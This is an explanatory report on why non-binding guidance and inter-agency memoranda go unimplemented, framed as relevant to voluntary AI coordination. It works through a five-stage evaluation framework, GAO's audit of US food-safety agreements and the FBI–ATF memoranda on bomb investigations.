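# Why non-binding guidance and inter-agency agreements go unimplemented, and what this means for voluntary coordination on AI

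## What non-binding agreements are and how their implementation is judged

A non-binding agreement is a written statement of what its signatories intend to do, which courts normally will not enforce. Government agencies use such agreements to settle which of them handles a case, share data or plan joint work. Governments also sign them with companies, and much of the cooperation between states and frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) relies on them. Signatories carry out some of these agreements and neglect others. The implementation gap is the difference between what signatories said they would do and what they did.

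Officials give these documents many titles, most of which fall under four headings. Non-binding guidance is an official document that recommends conduct without creating a legal duty. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives the example of the 2010 guidelines in which the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained how they would judge mergers between competitors. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written agreement that states what each party will do and is normally not enforceable in court. In March 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American securities and derivatives markets, announced an MOU on coordinating their work (SEC, 2026).

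A letter or statement of intent declares that the signatories plan to act or negotiate, usually without detailed tasks. The UK Government and the devolved governments describe their agreement on avoiding and resolving disputes as a statement of intent that is "binding in honour only". An inter-agency agreement is any written arrangement between government bodies to divide, share or coordinate work. The MOU is the most common form, but agencies also use others. In 1954, the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration signed a "working agreement" that only one of them would take action against a given party over prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise.

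A document's title does not reliably show what kind of agreement it is. The UK's governments call their overarching MOU "a statement of political intent" (Welsh Government, 2018), so it fits two categories. Titles are even less reliable between states, because some governments use the title "MOU" for texts they regard as binding. British drafters therefore signal their intention through vocabulary. A Council of Europe document on UK practice lists non-binding substitutes for treaty words: "will" for "shall", "participants" for "parties", and "come into operation" for "enter into force". Drafters are less careful with agreements inside government. Two British departments, Defra and FCDO (the environment and foreign ministries), used both "Parties" and "shall" in an MOU on healthcare for attachés abroad. That MOU is non-binding because it includes a clause stating that no legal rights or obligations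 arise from it.

### Legal effect in the United States and the United Kingdom

American MOUs look like contracts, with tasks and mutual commitments, but Freeman and Rossi describe them as "generally unenforceable and unreviewable by courts". If one agency ignores an MOU, its partner cannot sue for performance, and usually neither can a company or citizen who stood to gain from it. Freeman and Rossi think exceptions are fairly rare. In 2006, a federal court in Colorado held that it could review an MOU obligation to reallocate water for critical wildlife habitat, because environmental and administrative statutes gave it a basis for review.

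The staff manual of the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth-science agency, limits what a memorandum of understanding (MOU) can do. Under *Domestic Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), an MOU may not transfer money, personnel, supplies or equipment, or serve as the basis for a contract. For those purposes the agencies need a second document, which USGS calls an interagency agreement, using the term more narrowly than most people do. The sample MOU runs for five years but lets any party withdraw on written notice, with the notice period left blank for the drafters to fill in. The USGS signatory is generally the final arbiter of disputes, and the next option is to terminate the MOU. If the partner agency has the same rule, each agency decides disputes for itself.

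Unlike an ordinary MOU, a law passed by Congress can restrict an agency's freedom to disregard another agency's advice. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, agencies must consult the federal wildlife services before major actions, and an agency that disregards their advice risks penalties and a defeat in court. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydropower dams, it may reject other agencies' recommendations only if they conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish its findings when it does.

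British law reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In January 2015 the High Court considered an MOU under which NS&I, the state savings institution, would provide services to HMRC, the tax authority. In *Edenred (UK Group) Ltd v Her Majesty's Treasury and Others* it held that the MOU was not a public services contract under the procurement regulations, although it set out the services and charges in detail. The court regarded it as a record of what the people accountable to Parliament for public money could expect to receive. *Edenred v HMT* (2015), a judgment in the same litigation, calls such memoranda "usual practice between government departments". Unlike USGS, a British department may use an MOU to buy a service from another department, so a British MOU can involve payment without being legally binding.

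If courts will not enforce these documents, the other possible enforcer is a common superior, an authority above all the parties that can settle their disputes, such as a minister over two agencies. In practice, many arrangements give nobody that role. In *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities*, Frederick Kaiser (2011) of the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, separated collaboration among equals from coordination under a lead agency that can give orders. He wrote that the drawback of collaboration is that some members may take part inadequately or not at all. His example is the 2010 cybersecurity agreement between the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. It lists each department's duties in some detail, but neither has authority over the other. Both answer to the president, but that helps only if the president knows and cares about a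 lapse. It is disputed whether a superior's attention or the parties' own interests keep agreements alive.

### Why officials choose them

The most obvious reason agencies use non-binding agreements is that nobody else has to agree. An agency can sign an MOU without a vote in the legislature, and American agencies have broad discretion over whether to sign and in what form. According to the article *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, US agencies begin most inter-agency policymaking on their own initiative, without any formal requirement from Congress or the president. They seldom use the binding alternative, a joint regulation. Freeman and Rossi put joint rules at 3.9 per cent of all federal rules in 2010.

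Non-binding agreements can usually be reached quickly, but not always. USGS requires policy and legal reviews before anyone signs one, and nine federal agencies needed months in 2009 to agree on a memorandum about power lines.

Some officials value non-binding agreements more for their flexibility than for their speed. *Concordats, memorandums of understanding and other agreements* (Welsh Government, 2018) describes such documents as "informal and flexible", and the Welsh concordats with UK departments as open to regular review and change. Two agencies that have never shared data may not know which data they need. They can start with a short agreement and amend it by consent, whereas an error in a statute would remain until the legislature corrected it.

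Another, less creditable attraction of an MOU is that it lets the parties agree on wording when they have not agreed on substance. Freeman and Rossi list five purposes for which American agencies sign MOUs: drawing jurisdictional lines, sharing information, pursuing a common mission, coordinating approvals and, less often, settling substantive policy. Some MOUs, such as the one the Energy Department and the federal weather and ocean agency signed in 2011 for research on renewable energy, set out principles and leave the tasks to later "implementing arrangements". USGS goes further and requires its MOUs to be "written in very broad and general terms". Broad terms are sometimes prudent, but they also let two agencies that disagree about who should lead sign a sentence about "close cooperation" without resolving the disagreement.

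### Five stages of implementation

Evaluators can measure whether an agreement has worked at any of five stages, and their answer depends a good deal on which stage they choose. A result at one stage is weak evidence of the result at the next.

Signature comes first. It is easy to verify, and it proves that officials with authority approved a text.

The second stage is to name one official who answers for the work and has staff time and a budget. In June 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that studies how other agencies work, advised agencies to designate an official with primary responsibility for managing and monitoring each agreement (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2026). Funding is harder to secure. A USGS memorandum cannot transfer money, so a USGS office can sign one, follow every rule on MOUs and still have no extra money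 until someone negotiates the second document.

The third stage is a change in procedures or data systems. In 2005 FERC and the CFTC signed an MOU that set out how FERC would request data on futures and options and who it could disclose the data to. An evaluator can look for the corresponding forms, staff instructions and database access.

At the fourth stage, front-line staff change how they work. A form can exist without anyone filling it in, so the evaluator has to count the requests sent, cases referred and joint inspections carried out.

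The fifth stage is a changed outcome, compared with what would have happened anyway. The part of a result that would not have happened without the agreement is its additionality. As a formula it is simple:

additionality = outcome with the agreement − outcome without it

Nobody observes how much agencies would have coordinated without an agreement. Freeman and Rossi point out that officials in different agencies already call each other, exchange drafts and settle disputes informally. The proper baseline is therefore this existing contact, not "the absence of any coordination at all". One group of career officials from across the US government had met over lunch for twenty-five years to work on shared problems. An evaluator could easily credit an MOU among their agencies with what the lunches had achieved.

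An invented example shows how much the stages can differ. Suppose one inspectorate checks care homes for quality of care and another checks them for fire safety. Each agrees to pass on any serious finding that concerns the other. After a year, an evaluator collects these figures.

| Stage | What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Inspectorates that signed | 2 of 2 (100%) |
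| Named owner with money | Inspectorates with a responsible official and a budget | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Changed procedures or data systems | Regional offices with a referral form | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Changed conduct | Serious findings passed on, out of all that the agreement covers | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Changed outcome | Dangerous faults repaired because of the agreement | 1 |

The last figure, the number of additional repairs the agreement produced, has to be estimated. Four of the eight findings passed on led to repairs. In the year before the agreement, inspectors who happened to know each other passed on findings by telephone that led to three repairs. If that would have continued without the agreement, the agreement produced one additional repair (4 − 3). If two of those inspectors had since retired and only one repair would have followed without the agreement, it produced three. The observed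 number of repairs is four in either case. An evaluator could compare the three offices that adopted the form with the nine that did not, but the three may have been the keenest offices to begin with.

High compliance does not guarantee additionality either. If the inspectors had passed on 380 of the 400 findings, their score at the fourth stage would have been excellent. But if they had passed on 375 the year before, the agreement would have changed very little.

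The permitting of American power lines roughly fits the first pattern. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays, told the Energy Department to coordinate the federal permits that a large transmission line needs. The department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in 2006. Freeman and Rossi report that it had little effect and that applicants still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009 nine agencies signed a new memorandum. It gave the lead for projects on federal land to the departments that manage most of that land, set timelines and provided for a single administrative record. These are better instructions for the second and third stages. To judge their value, one would compare permit times under the new memorandum with the times applicants would have faced without it.

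### Four kinds of gap

An evaluator cannot tell from a score of 2 per cent what went wrong. The inspectorates might have signed the agreement and then done nothing to carry it out, with no responsible official, no form and no referrals. The 2006 memorandum on power lines is close to this, at least in the treatment that applicants received.

Work under an agreement can also begin and then lapse. Suppose inspectors passed on 30 findings a month until the coordinator changed jobs in the summer, and none after that. The annual total would suggest mediocre performance, but the monthly figures would show that the work went well and then stopped. Freeman and Rossi note that agencies sometimes let their MOUs languish for years, and that a disgruntled agency can block one by refusing to cooperate. An evaluator should distinguish a lapse from a proper ending. A party that gives written notice under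 the usual exit clause hasn't broken the agreement, and neither have parties whose five-year term runs out. The result for the public may be the same, but the remedy differs, because a lapsed agreement can be revived while one that a party has left has to be renegotiated.

Partial implementation is probably the hardest outcome to describe fairly, because an average hides which clauses were carried out and where. If three of twelve offices pass on all their findings and the other nine pass on none, the agreement works in a quarter of the country. If all twelve pass on findings about fire hazards but withhold those about staff, the signatories have carried out one clause and dropped another. Reporting by clause and by office shows these differences.

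Sometimes an evaluator cannot tell whether an agreement has been implemented. Freeman and Rossi found no single database of American inter-agency agreements in 2012. Hundreds of MOUs were in use by the time of ACUS's *Agreements Between Agencies with Related Regulatory Responsibilities* (2025), and they varied in structure, detail and public availability. ACUS had already proposed improvements to such agreements in 2012, but in 2026 it still found no uniform framework for managing or monitoring them. Its newer recommendations, which are themselves non-binding, include progress metrics, periodic reviews and public repositories. According to the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties*, the UK does not publish its MOUs with other states or register them with the United Nations. ACUS accepts national security and law enforcement as good reasons for secrecy. Vague terms such as "close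 cooperation" make implementation just as hard to judge, because no one can count instances of them.

An apparent gap in implementation may not be real if nobody can verify what was done. If the two inspectorates pass on their findings by telephone and keep no log, outsiders cannot tell a year with 8 referrals from a year with 300.

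## Seventy-one agreements among US food-safety agencies

To check whether agencies keep their agreements, an auditor first needs to know which agreements exist. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to list the ones on food safety. Its report, *Oversight of Food Safety Activities* (2005), also compared two of the agreements with what inspectors were doing in the field.

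Congress divided responsibility for food safety by product, so the agencies have a lot to coordinate. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees meat, poultry and processed egg products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers nearly everything else, including seafood, milk and eggs in the shell. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for pesticide residues, and the National Marine Fisheries Service inspects seafood plants that pay for the service.

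Both USDA and FDA therefore inspect a cannery that makes baked beans with and without bacon, USDA at least daily and FDA every one to five years. At one cannery, USDA inspectors objected to painting the sterilising equipment because chips might fall into the food. An FDA inspector then told the company to paint it because dirt is easier to see on a light surface. The company did so and later had to remove the paint.

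### How GAO compiled the list

The auditors asked USDA, FDA, EPA and the fisheries service for a copy of every active food-safety agreement. If one signatory supplied an agreement and another did not, they asked the second agency about it. They collected 71 agreements, and the largest group, 31, concerned inspection and enforcement. Twenty-four of the 71 expressly aimed to reduce duplication or make better use of resources.

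Only 7 of the 71 agreements were on every signatory's list, and 41 others were listed by just one signatory. GAO's auditors found three more, through earlier work or internet searches, that no agency had mentioned. However, 21 of the 71 involved only one of the four agencies, alongside a body such as the Treasury or the Army, so none of the other three agencies could have listed them.

USDA officials said the department was not party to any agreement on chemical residues in food, but FDA and EPA both produced one that USDA had signed. FDA's *MOU 225-85-8400*, which appears to be that agreement, names two USDA agencies as parties.

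Of the agencies reviewed, only USDA's animal and plant health service had a database from which it could readily list its agreements. About a third of the 71 agreements were decades old. One from 1978, on teaching farmers to use animal drugs, still named a USDA office that no longer existed.

An inspector can follow a procedure without knowing which memorandum it came from, so the work under an agreement may have continued after the document was forgotten. GAO could not determine which of the 71 agreements the agencies were using. It studied two inspection agreements closely, because inspection took most of the money, and visited district offices responsible for 13 states. Those two agreements are well documented, but they are not a random sample of the 71.

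### The 1999 agreement on jointly inspected plants

On 23 February 1999, FDA and USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) signed a memorandum about plants that handle food regulated by both, replacing one from 1983. A 1997 report to the president had suggested that FSIS inspectors, who were already in these plants, might also carry out FDA's inspections. A former USDA official who signed the memorandum told GAO that the memorandum was meant as the first step towards this.

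FDA's *MOU 225-99-2001* has twelve provisions. The simplest called for an annual list of the plants the agreement covered. The agencies drew one up in 1999 and did not update it until 2004, when the auditors raised the matter. By then neither agency could readily say how many plants were covered, and they gave the auditors several lists with between 1,152 and 1,867 entries. In December 2004 FDA produced a list of 1,451 plants and was still checking about 400 more.

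The most important provisions concerned the exchange of findings. When an inspector found a problem such as dangerously contaminated food or a food handler with hepatitis, the district office was to tell its counterpart promptly. The counterpart was to reply within 30 days, explain what it had done and use the information in planning its own work. GAO found that field staff were not routinely passing on findings such as sanitation problems, and that the agencies had not looked into building a system to track them. A USDA district official pointed out that rodents can affect products regulated by either agency. FDA therefore planned its rare visits without the benefit of what USDA learned on its daily ones.

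The agreement's drafting may explain part of this gap. It required FDA to report any processing condition that could spoil a USDA product, but required FSIS to report only more serious matters, such as food likely to cause grave harm or a decision to withhold its mark of inspection. It did not clearly require FSIS to send the ordinary sanitation findings from USDA's daily visits, which would have helped FDA most.

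The provision on computers was even weaker, since the agencies promised only to "explore the feasibility" of giving each other access. In 2005 they still had separate databases, and the inspectors the auditors met knew little about a plant's record with the other agency. Several said this information might help them focus on past violations.

The agencies held 28 joint training sessions in the first year and none after that. The agreement let them decide how much training was necessary, so they did not clearly break it. But inspectors in the plant are often the first to notice a problem, and a new inspector who had never heard of the agreement had no reason to report one to the other agency.

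The agencies also promised to set up a group on joint enforcement, which was to report by 1 March 1999, six days after they signed. A model letter attached to the agreement dates the agreement 22 January, so the drafters probably expected an earlier signature and did not adjust the deadline.

The last provision called for a review after one year, which the agencies carried out. In their 2000 evaluation, they judged the experience largely successful because each agency had learned about the other's operations and about ways to cooperate. They also recommended giving FSIS access to FDA's inspection database, updating the list of plants more often, and training inspectors on the agreement. They expected significant savings in staff, administration and travel. By 2005, according to GAO, the agencies had neither carried out these recommendations nor checked the agreement's effectiveness again.

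The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, replied, correctly, that the agreement required no further evaluation. The agencies had complied with the review clause, but the agreement made no one responsible for acting on the review. It named a liaison officer in each agency but gave neither officer any duties.

Both departments told the auditors that the agreement had been largely successful. Health and Human Services cited yearly changes in the number of joint plants as evidence that local offices were meeting, which is hard to reconcile with a list that nobody updated for five years. The departments had a better argument about scale, since joint plants were less than 2 per cent of the country's food plants and USDA expected little saving from closer coordination.

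A rough calculation supports USDA. FDA put the cost of an inspection at about $4,000, so one visit to each of the 1,451 plants would cost:

1,451 × $4,000 ≈ $5.8 million

FDA spread those visits over one to five years. In fiscal year 2003 alone, it spent about $219 million on food inspection and enforcement. Even if FSIS had taken over every visit, FDA would have saved less than 3 per cent of that budget, and it would probably have had to reimburse USDA. That figure leaves out the health benefit of knowing a plant's record, which nobody had estimated, but the small saving helps explain why no senior official made the agreement a priority.

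### The 1974 agreement on seafood

Seafood companies pay the fisheries service to inspect and certify their plants because their customers want the certificate. In 2005 the service inspected about 275 plants that FDA also inspected. Under a 1974 memorandum, the service was to apply FDA's requirements in these plants, and FDA was to minimize its own inspections there. FDA was also to tell the service promptly when it seized products from one of these plants, and to invite the service's inspectors to observe FDA inspections.

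GAO found that FDA ignored the service's inspections when deciding how often to visit a plant and rarely told the service about seizures. A senior fisheries official said his agency sent FDA its inspection results and received none in return.

FDA officials gave two reasons. They thought the fisheries service might have a conflict of interest, since it took money from the companies it inspected and had no regulatory powers. They also said they did not know which companies the service was inspecting at any one time, because its contracts changed with the market.

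The service answered that USDA's marketing agency also charges companies for grading meat, poultry and eggs, and that its inspectors were objective despite the fees. When they found breaches of FDA rules, they referred the company to FDA or to state authorities. The service kept a current list of companies on its website and readily gave the auditors a copy.

FDA's second reason is weak, since officials could have looked up the list. The worry about fees is more serious, because an inspector whose client can cancel the contract has a motive to be lenient. The fact that another agency also charges fees does not remove that motive. But the 1974 agreement itself referred to companies under contract to the service, so FDA knew about the arrangement when it signed. If it had since changed its mind, it could have renegotiated or withdrawn, but it left the agreement in force and did not follow it.

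FDA's leadership did not share the officials' doubts, or at least thought them manageable. In January 2004 the FDA commissioner wrote to the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the fisheries service's parent agency, with proposals for closer cooperation, including commissioning fisheries inspectors to work on FDA's behalf. He noted that this could save money because the inspectors might already be in the plant, so FDA would not have to send anyone. A 2002 law allowed FDA to commission other federal officials in this way, and FDA had used it in 2003 to commission customs officers at ports.

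NOAA was willing, and its officials estimated they could provide up to 22 full-time field inspectors. Yet by March 2005 FDA had not commissioned any, and its officials told GAO that they had not yet considered such agreements with agencies other than customs. They also still cited the conflict of interest. The commissioner's proposal might have met that objection. The 2002 law requires any such agreement to address reimbursement between the agencies, so FDA could have paid for the inspection instead of the seafood company.

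In May 2009 NOAA sent FDA a draft of a new memorandum. GAO later closed its recommendation on seafood inspections as not implemented because the agencies had not signed the new memorandum.

### Cooperation in emergencies

The 1999 agreement worked better when something had gone badly wrong. When FDA investigators learned that a sample of chicken salad had tested positive for listeria, a bacterium that can kill people with weak immune systems, they alerted USDA, and a recall followed. In another case, the two agencies shared information about a severe rodent infestation, which led to the seizure of millions of pounds of food regulated by one agency or the other. Their district managers also helped each other with the beef recall after a cow was found to have mad cow disease in December 2003.

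GAO did not explain why emergency cooperation outlasted routine cooperation, but the cases suggest some reasons. An emergency gives officials a particular plant and product to discuss. The agency that receives the call is itself legally responsible for some of the food in that plant. If an official stays silent and people fall ill, investigators may later ask who knew. With an ordinary sanitation report, by contrast, the sender does extra work for another agency's benefit, the recipient may not visit the plant for years, and nobody notices if the report never arrives.

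Coordinating in an emergency also takes less preparation. A district manager can telephone a counterpart without a shared database or a complete list of plants. Routine exchange depends on both, and on inspectors who know what to pass on, so it suffered as soon as the agencies stopped maintaining the list and training people. There is little sign that the agencies fought over territory, as the FBI and the federal firearms bureau did over bomb investigations.

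The emergencies are limited evidence that the agreement helped. The agencies chose the examples themselves, and nobody counted the times one office should have called the other and did not. Officials also told the auditors that they regularly cooperated informally, and both agencies belonged to national networks for tracking foodborne illness. Some of these recalls would probably have happened without the agreement. In terms of the five stages of implementation, staff had changed what they did, but the effect on outcomes, beyond what would have happened anyway, is unknown.

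### What changed after 2005

GAO made seven recommendations and tracked each agency's response separately, which gave 17 results. It closed 10 as implemented and 7 as not implemented, the last of them in 2009. The count of 10 slightly overstates the agencies' progress, because GAO relied on their own accounts for several of them. GAO also recommended that USDA and FDA examine whether a joint training programme was feasible, and counted this as implemented after they examined the idea and decided it was not feasible.

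USDA made at least one change that outsiders could check. In June 2005 FSIS issued a directive that told its inspectors what to do in joint plants and which findings its district offices should report to FDA. FSIS also added a field to its inspection database to mark these plants. FDA's parent department told GAO in 2005 that FDA had already identified all its memoranda, but in September 2009 GAO closed its recommendation to inventory the agreements as not implemented, because FDA had not supplied enough information to show that it had done so. FDA had not commissioned USDA's inspectors either.

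In February 2014, Congress passed a farm law that moved catfish inspection towards USDA and directed the department to sign a memorandum with FDA to avoid duplicating work. The agencies signed it within three months and later agreed that the transfer was complete. This was easier than the task in 1999 because a transfer can be finished, whereas the agencies have to keep exchanging inspection findings for as long as both inspect.

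The agencies announced a broader agreement on coordination in January 2018. In March 2019 they divided the oversight of meat grown from animal cells. FDA supervises the collection and growth of the cells, and FSIS takes over at harvest and supervises processing and labelling. A producer deals with both agencies in turn, so it would soon notice if either failed to do its part, but no company has a similar interest in whether FDA reads USDA's sanitation reports.

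In July 2021 the two agencies replaced the 1999 agreement. FDA's *MOU 225-20-019* differs from it in several of the provisions that had lapsed.

| Subject | 1999 agreement | 2021 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| List of joint plants | Annual update; includes warehouses | Annual update; only plants that prepare or pack food |
| Sanitation findings | No general duty on FSIS to report them | Both agencies report significant problems, such as rodents |
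| Reply to a report | Within 30 days | No deadline |
| Training | Joint training as the agencies think necessary | No provision |
| Access to each other's computers | Agencies explore whether it is feasible | No provision |
| Review | Once, after a year | Every five years |
| Ending the agreement | Either agency, on 30 days' notice | Mutual written consent |

Some of these changes are improvements. The duty to report rodents and similar problems corrects the omission in the 1999 text, and repeated reviews, the first of which was due in July 2026, are better than a single one. But the agencies also dropped the reply deadline, the training and the plan for shared computer access. That narrows the implementation gap on paper because the agencies now promise less, but it leaves an FDA inspector no better informed. The shorter list will likewise be easier to maintain because it covers less. Warehouses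 made up 539 of the 1,451 plants in 2004.

Record-keeping has improved too. FSIS now publishes a dated list of its agreements, the kind of inventory the auditors had asked for. According to Daily Intake's *USDA FSIS, FDA, and EPA Release MOU Clarifying Interagency Cooperation* (2026), FSIS, FDA and EPA announced a memorandum in July 2026 on drug residues, pesticides and other contaminants in meat, poultry and eggs, and this time USDA publicised its part.

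Nobody has taken charge of the system as a whole. A presidential working group on food safety was supposed to improve coordination, but Food Engineering (2016) reported that it had not met for more than three years. In 2017 GAO asked the Executive Office of the President for a national strategy. GAO's *Improving Federal Oversight of Food Safety* says the strategy would establish sustained leadership, identify the resources needed and explain how officials would monitor progress. In January 2025, White House budget officials told GAO that there were no plans for one.

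In February 2025 the auditors reported that the agencies had missed most of their goals for reducing foodborne illness, including the joint ones, according to Food Safety News' *Government Accountability Office says the country needs a unified food safety system* (2025). Poor coordination may have contributed, but illness rates also depend on farms, kitchens and bacteria, so the missed goals are weak evidence about the agreements. Food Safety Magazine noted that FDA has not met Congress's targets for food inspections since 2018. This is more relevant to the agreements, because an agency short of inspections could make good use of the findings of USDA staff who are in some of the same plants every day.

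Agencies have carried out other legal duties more fully. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) found that FDA had completed most, but not all, of what a 2011 law on preventing foodborne illness required. In November 2026, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* covered cyberattacks on the food industry, where a defence law for fiscal year 2021 gives USDA and FDA 16 duties. The agencies had met most of them, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* (2026). But neither was giving the federal cybersecurity agency continuous, real-time information about threats, as the law requires, and neither had run an exercise for the industry.

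Both agencies blamed a lack of staff and money. The USDA office responsible had nobody working on these duties full time and no funds appropriated for them, and FDA had no dedicated budget for the work. Routine information-sharing had failed again, this time even though a statute required it, so a binding duty was not enough without people to carry it out.

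## The FBI and ATF memoranda on bomb investigations

The food-safety agencies belonged to different departments and had no common superior below the president. The FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), however, have both answered to the Attorney General since January 2003, when ATF moved from the Treasury to the Justice Department. In 2004 the Attorney General told them how to divide bomb investigations, and in 2008 they signed an MOU on the same subject.

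*Explosives Investigation Coordination*, an October 2009 report by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, reported that FBI and ATF agents were still arguing over who was in charge and sometimes racing each other to the scene. The auditors interviewed more than 100 employees of the two agencies, visited eight locations where both had offices, and surveyed field managers, explosives specialists and the commanders of local bomb squads.

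### Two claims to the same bomb

Congress gave both agencies the power to investigate most bombings. ATF enforces the federal laws on explosives and arson, so it regards any criminal use of a bomb as within its jurisdiction, whatever the motive. The FBI is responsible for terrorism and for crimes such as bank robbery and hate crimes, and it treats a bomb as one of the weapons used to commit them. Its claim therefore depends on motive, which agents often don't know when they arrive at the scene. Both agencies accepted that few bombings involve terrorism.

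The FBI and ATF had tried to divide the work before, in a 1973 memorandum of understanding that the Postal Service also signed. It split cases mainly by where the bomb was. ATF took shops, warehouses and Treasury buildings, and the FBI took most other federal property. But the FBI could also claim any case that looked from the outset like the work of terrorists or revolutionaries.

In 2000, five field chiefs from each agency drafted a more precise arrangement, known as the Fair Oaks Accords, which the agencies never adopted. The agencies would have run "50/50" investigations of bombings at reproductive health clinics, places of worship and colleges, and of bombings linked to environmental or animal-rights movements. Evidence from clinics and places of worship would have gone to ATF's laboratories, and evidence from colleges and movement-linked bombings to the FBI's.

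A review group chaired by ATF tried again in the spring of 2004. The FBI rejected the group's report and submitted its own. On 11 August, Attorney General John Ashcroft issued a memorandum to both agencies, which was an order rather than an agreement between them.

### The wording on who leads

| Question | Attorney General's memorandum, 2004 | FBI–ATF MOU, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally leads? | ATF "shall control the investigation of all explosives incidents", with two exceptions | "the agency with responsibility for the underlying felony will assume investigative lead" |
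| What if it is terrorism? | A Joint Terrorism Task Force leads, once it determines that the incident is related to terrorism | A Joint Terrorism Task Force is responsible |
| What about other FBI crimes? | The FBI leads where it "traditionally has exercised jurisdiction", as in bank robberies | The underlying felony decides |
| What if the motive is unclear? | No express rule | The agencies investigate jointly while their local chiefs work out who has jurisdiction |
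| Who settles disputes? | The Deputy Attorney General | The local chiefs, then the agencies' headquarters |

The exceptions in Ashcroft's memorandum weaken the advantage it seems to give ATF. They cover the terrorism task forces, which the FBI leads, and the FBI's "traditional" jurisdiction, which includes many crimes that people can commit with a bomb. The auditors concluded that each agency could logically claim a right to respond to almost every incident.

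The 2008 text is even vaguer. If a robber blows up a bank's safe, the underlying felony is bank robbery and the FBI leads. If the bombing is itself the felony, both agencies have jurisdiction and the text doesn't establish which one leads. It cites both the 1973 and the 2004 memoranda as support, although those two divide cases differently. It also calls for protocols on joint responses, which the agencies had not written by the time of the audit.

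Some of this vagueness reflects a real difficulty, since a rule based on motive can't assign a lead agency before anyone knows the motive. A default rule could assign one before then, but neither agency had given up its claim to lead. They had not adopted the specific accords of 2000, and in 2008 they signed a sentence that each could read in its own favour, which probably made agreement possible.

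### What agents made of it

The auditors asked managers and specialists which agency leads under the 2008 memorandum when a link to terrorism is unclear. The main answers, as percentages of those who replied, were:

| Reading | ATF managers | FBI managers | ATF specialists | FBI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI leads until it is clear there is no link to terrorism | 5 | 30 | 4 | 46 |
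| ATF leads until a link to terrorism or another traditional FBI crime is clear | 17 | 7 | 40 | 2 |
| Both lead jointly until such a link is clear | 61 | 42 | 31 | 24 |
| The local chiefs decide case by case | 17 | 21 | 20 | 16 |

Managers were much less divided than specialists, who are more likely to meet at a bomb scene. Joint leadership was the managers' most common answer in both agencies, and it is probably the most faithful reading of the text. Only 18 ATF managers replied, so 17 per cent of them is three people.

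The auditors heard about recent disputes in six of the eight locations. In November 2007 someone found a pipe bomb in an engineer's truck at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The FBI treated it as possible terrorism, ATF learned of it several hours later, and agents argued about it in front of the local bomb squads. In December 2008 a bomb outside an Oregon bank killed a bomb technician. Local prosecutors asked ATF to investigate, and the FBI objected, partly because it had jurisdiction over the underlying crime. Some managers admitted to working on the principle that the first agency to arrive would lead.

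Of the specialists who replied to the survey, 33 per cent at ATF and 40 per cent at the FBI had been involved in a dispute during fiscal years 2007 and 2008. More than a third of specialists did not reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. Even if none of the non-respondents had been in a dispute, the shares would be about 21 per cent for ATF and 25 per cent for the FBI. These figures count people rather than disputes, and several specialists may have described the same dispute.

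The auditors called disputes between the FBI and ATF relatively infrequent. Only 14 per cent of the local bomb squad commanders who replied had seen one. Four in five managers said the agencies worked well together, although most of those managers mentioned isolated problems.

The FBI and ATF could cooperate very well when the rule was clear. After a bombing at the federal courthouse in San Diego in May 2008, the FBI took the lead because the target was a federal building, and ATF supported it. Headquarters officials offered this case as an example, and the auditors checked it and called the coordination exemplary.

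### Instructions that nobody enforced

Ashcroft's memorandum also covered databases, training, laboratories and dogs. Several of these instructions were plain enough for anyone to check.

The Attorney General ordered a single database of arson and explosives incidents, run by ATF, and barred other parts of the Justice Department from keeping the same information elsewhere. The FBI handed over its old records in 2004 but reported nothing afterwards. From 2004 to 2008 it logged 4,454 incidents in an internal system. FBI managers said they used that system only to allocate resources and evaluate staff, and did not have to share its contents. But a federal statute also requires agencies to report such incidents, and the auditors found that neither the FBI nor ATF was complying with it.

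ATF had won control of the database, yet its agents reported only 248 (about 30 per cent) of the 819 explosives incidents they opened between March and June 2008. Rivalry with the FBI does not explain this. Since 2004, ATF had three times changed its rules on who should enter the data. Both agencies also relied on reports from local bomb squads, which had no duty to file them. Filing a report meant going through 12 web screens, whereas the FBI's old system had accepted a fax, and passwords expired after 60 days without use. Only 29 per cent of the squad commanders who replied said their squads reported incidents almost all the time.

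Ashcroft also wanted a board, chaired by the Deputy Attorney General or a stand-in, to report within 90 days on whether to merge the agencies' explosives training. The department never convened it. Auditors calculated that the two agencies had spent or proposed spending $111 million on separate training facilities, all at the same army base in Alabama. The $111 million overstates the effect of the missing board, because the FBI's $23 million school opened in 2004 and much of that money must already have been committed.

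One training instruction was badly drafted. Ashcroft put ATF in charge of the budget, curriculum, teaching and scheduling of courses on investigating explosions, but in the next paragraph he let the instructors stay with their own agencies and carry on teaching as before. The two agencies' courses were essentially the same, but 92 per cent of FBI specialists and 83 per cent of ATF specialists said they rarely or never coordinated them.

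A laboratory board did meet in September 2004, and its members agreed to exchange organisation charts. It later became a council of laboratory directors that met three times a year. The council was supposed to recommend how the department should share out laboratory work, but the department could not find any report in which it had done so. There was work to share out, since between 2004 and 2008 ATF's laboratories took a little over four months on average to process explosives evidence, while the FBI's took more than two years. The FBI said that closing its files on the Pentagon attack had distorted its figure for 2006.

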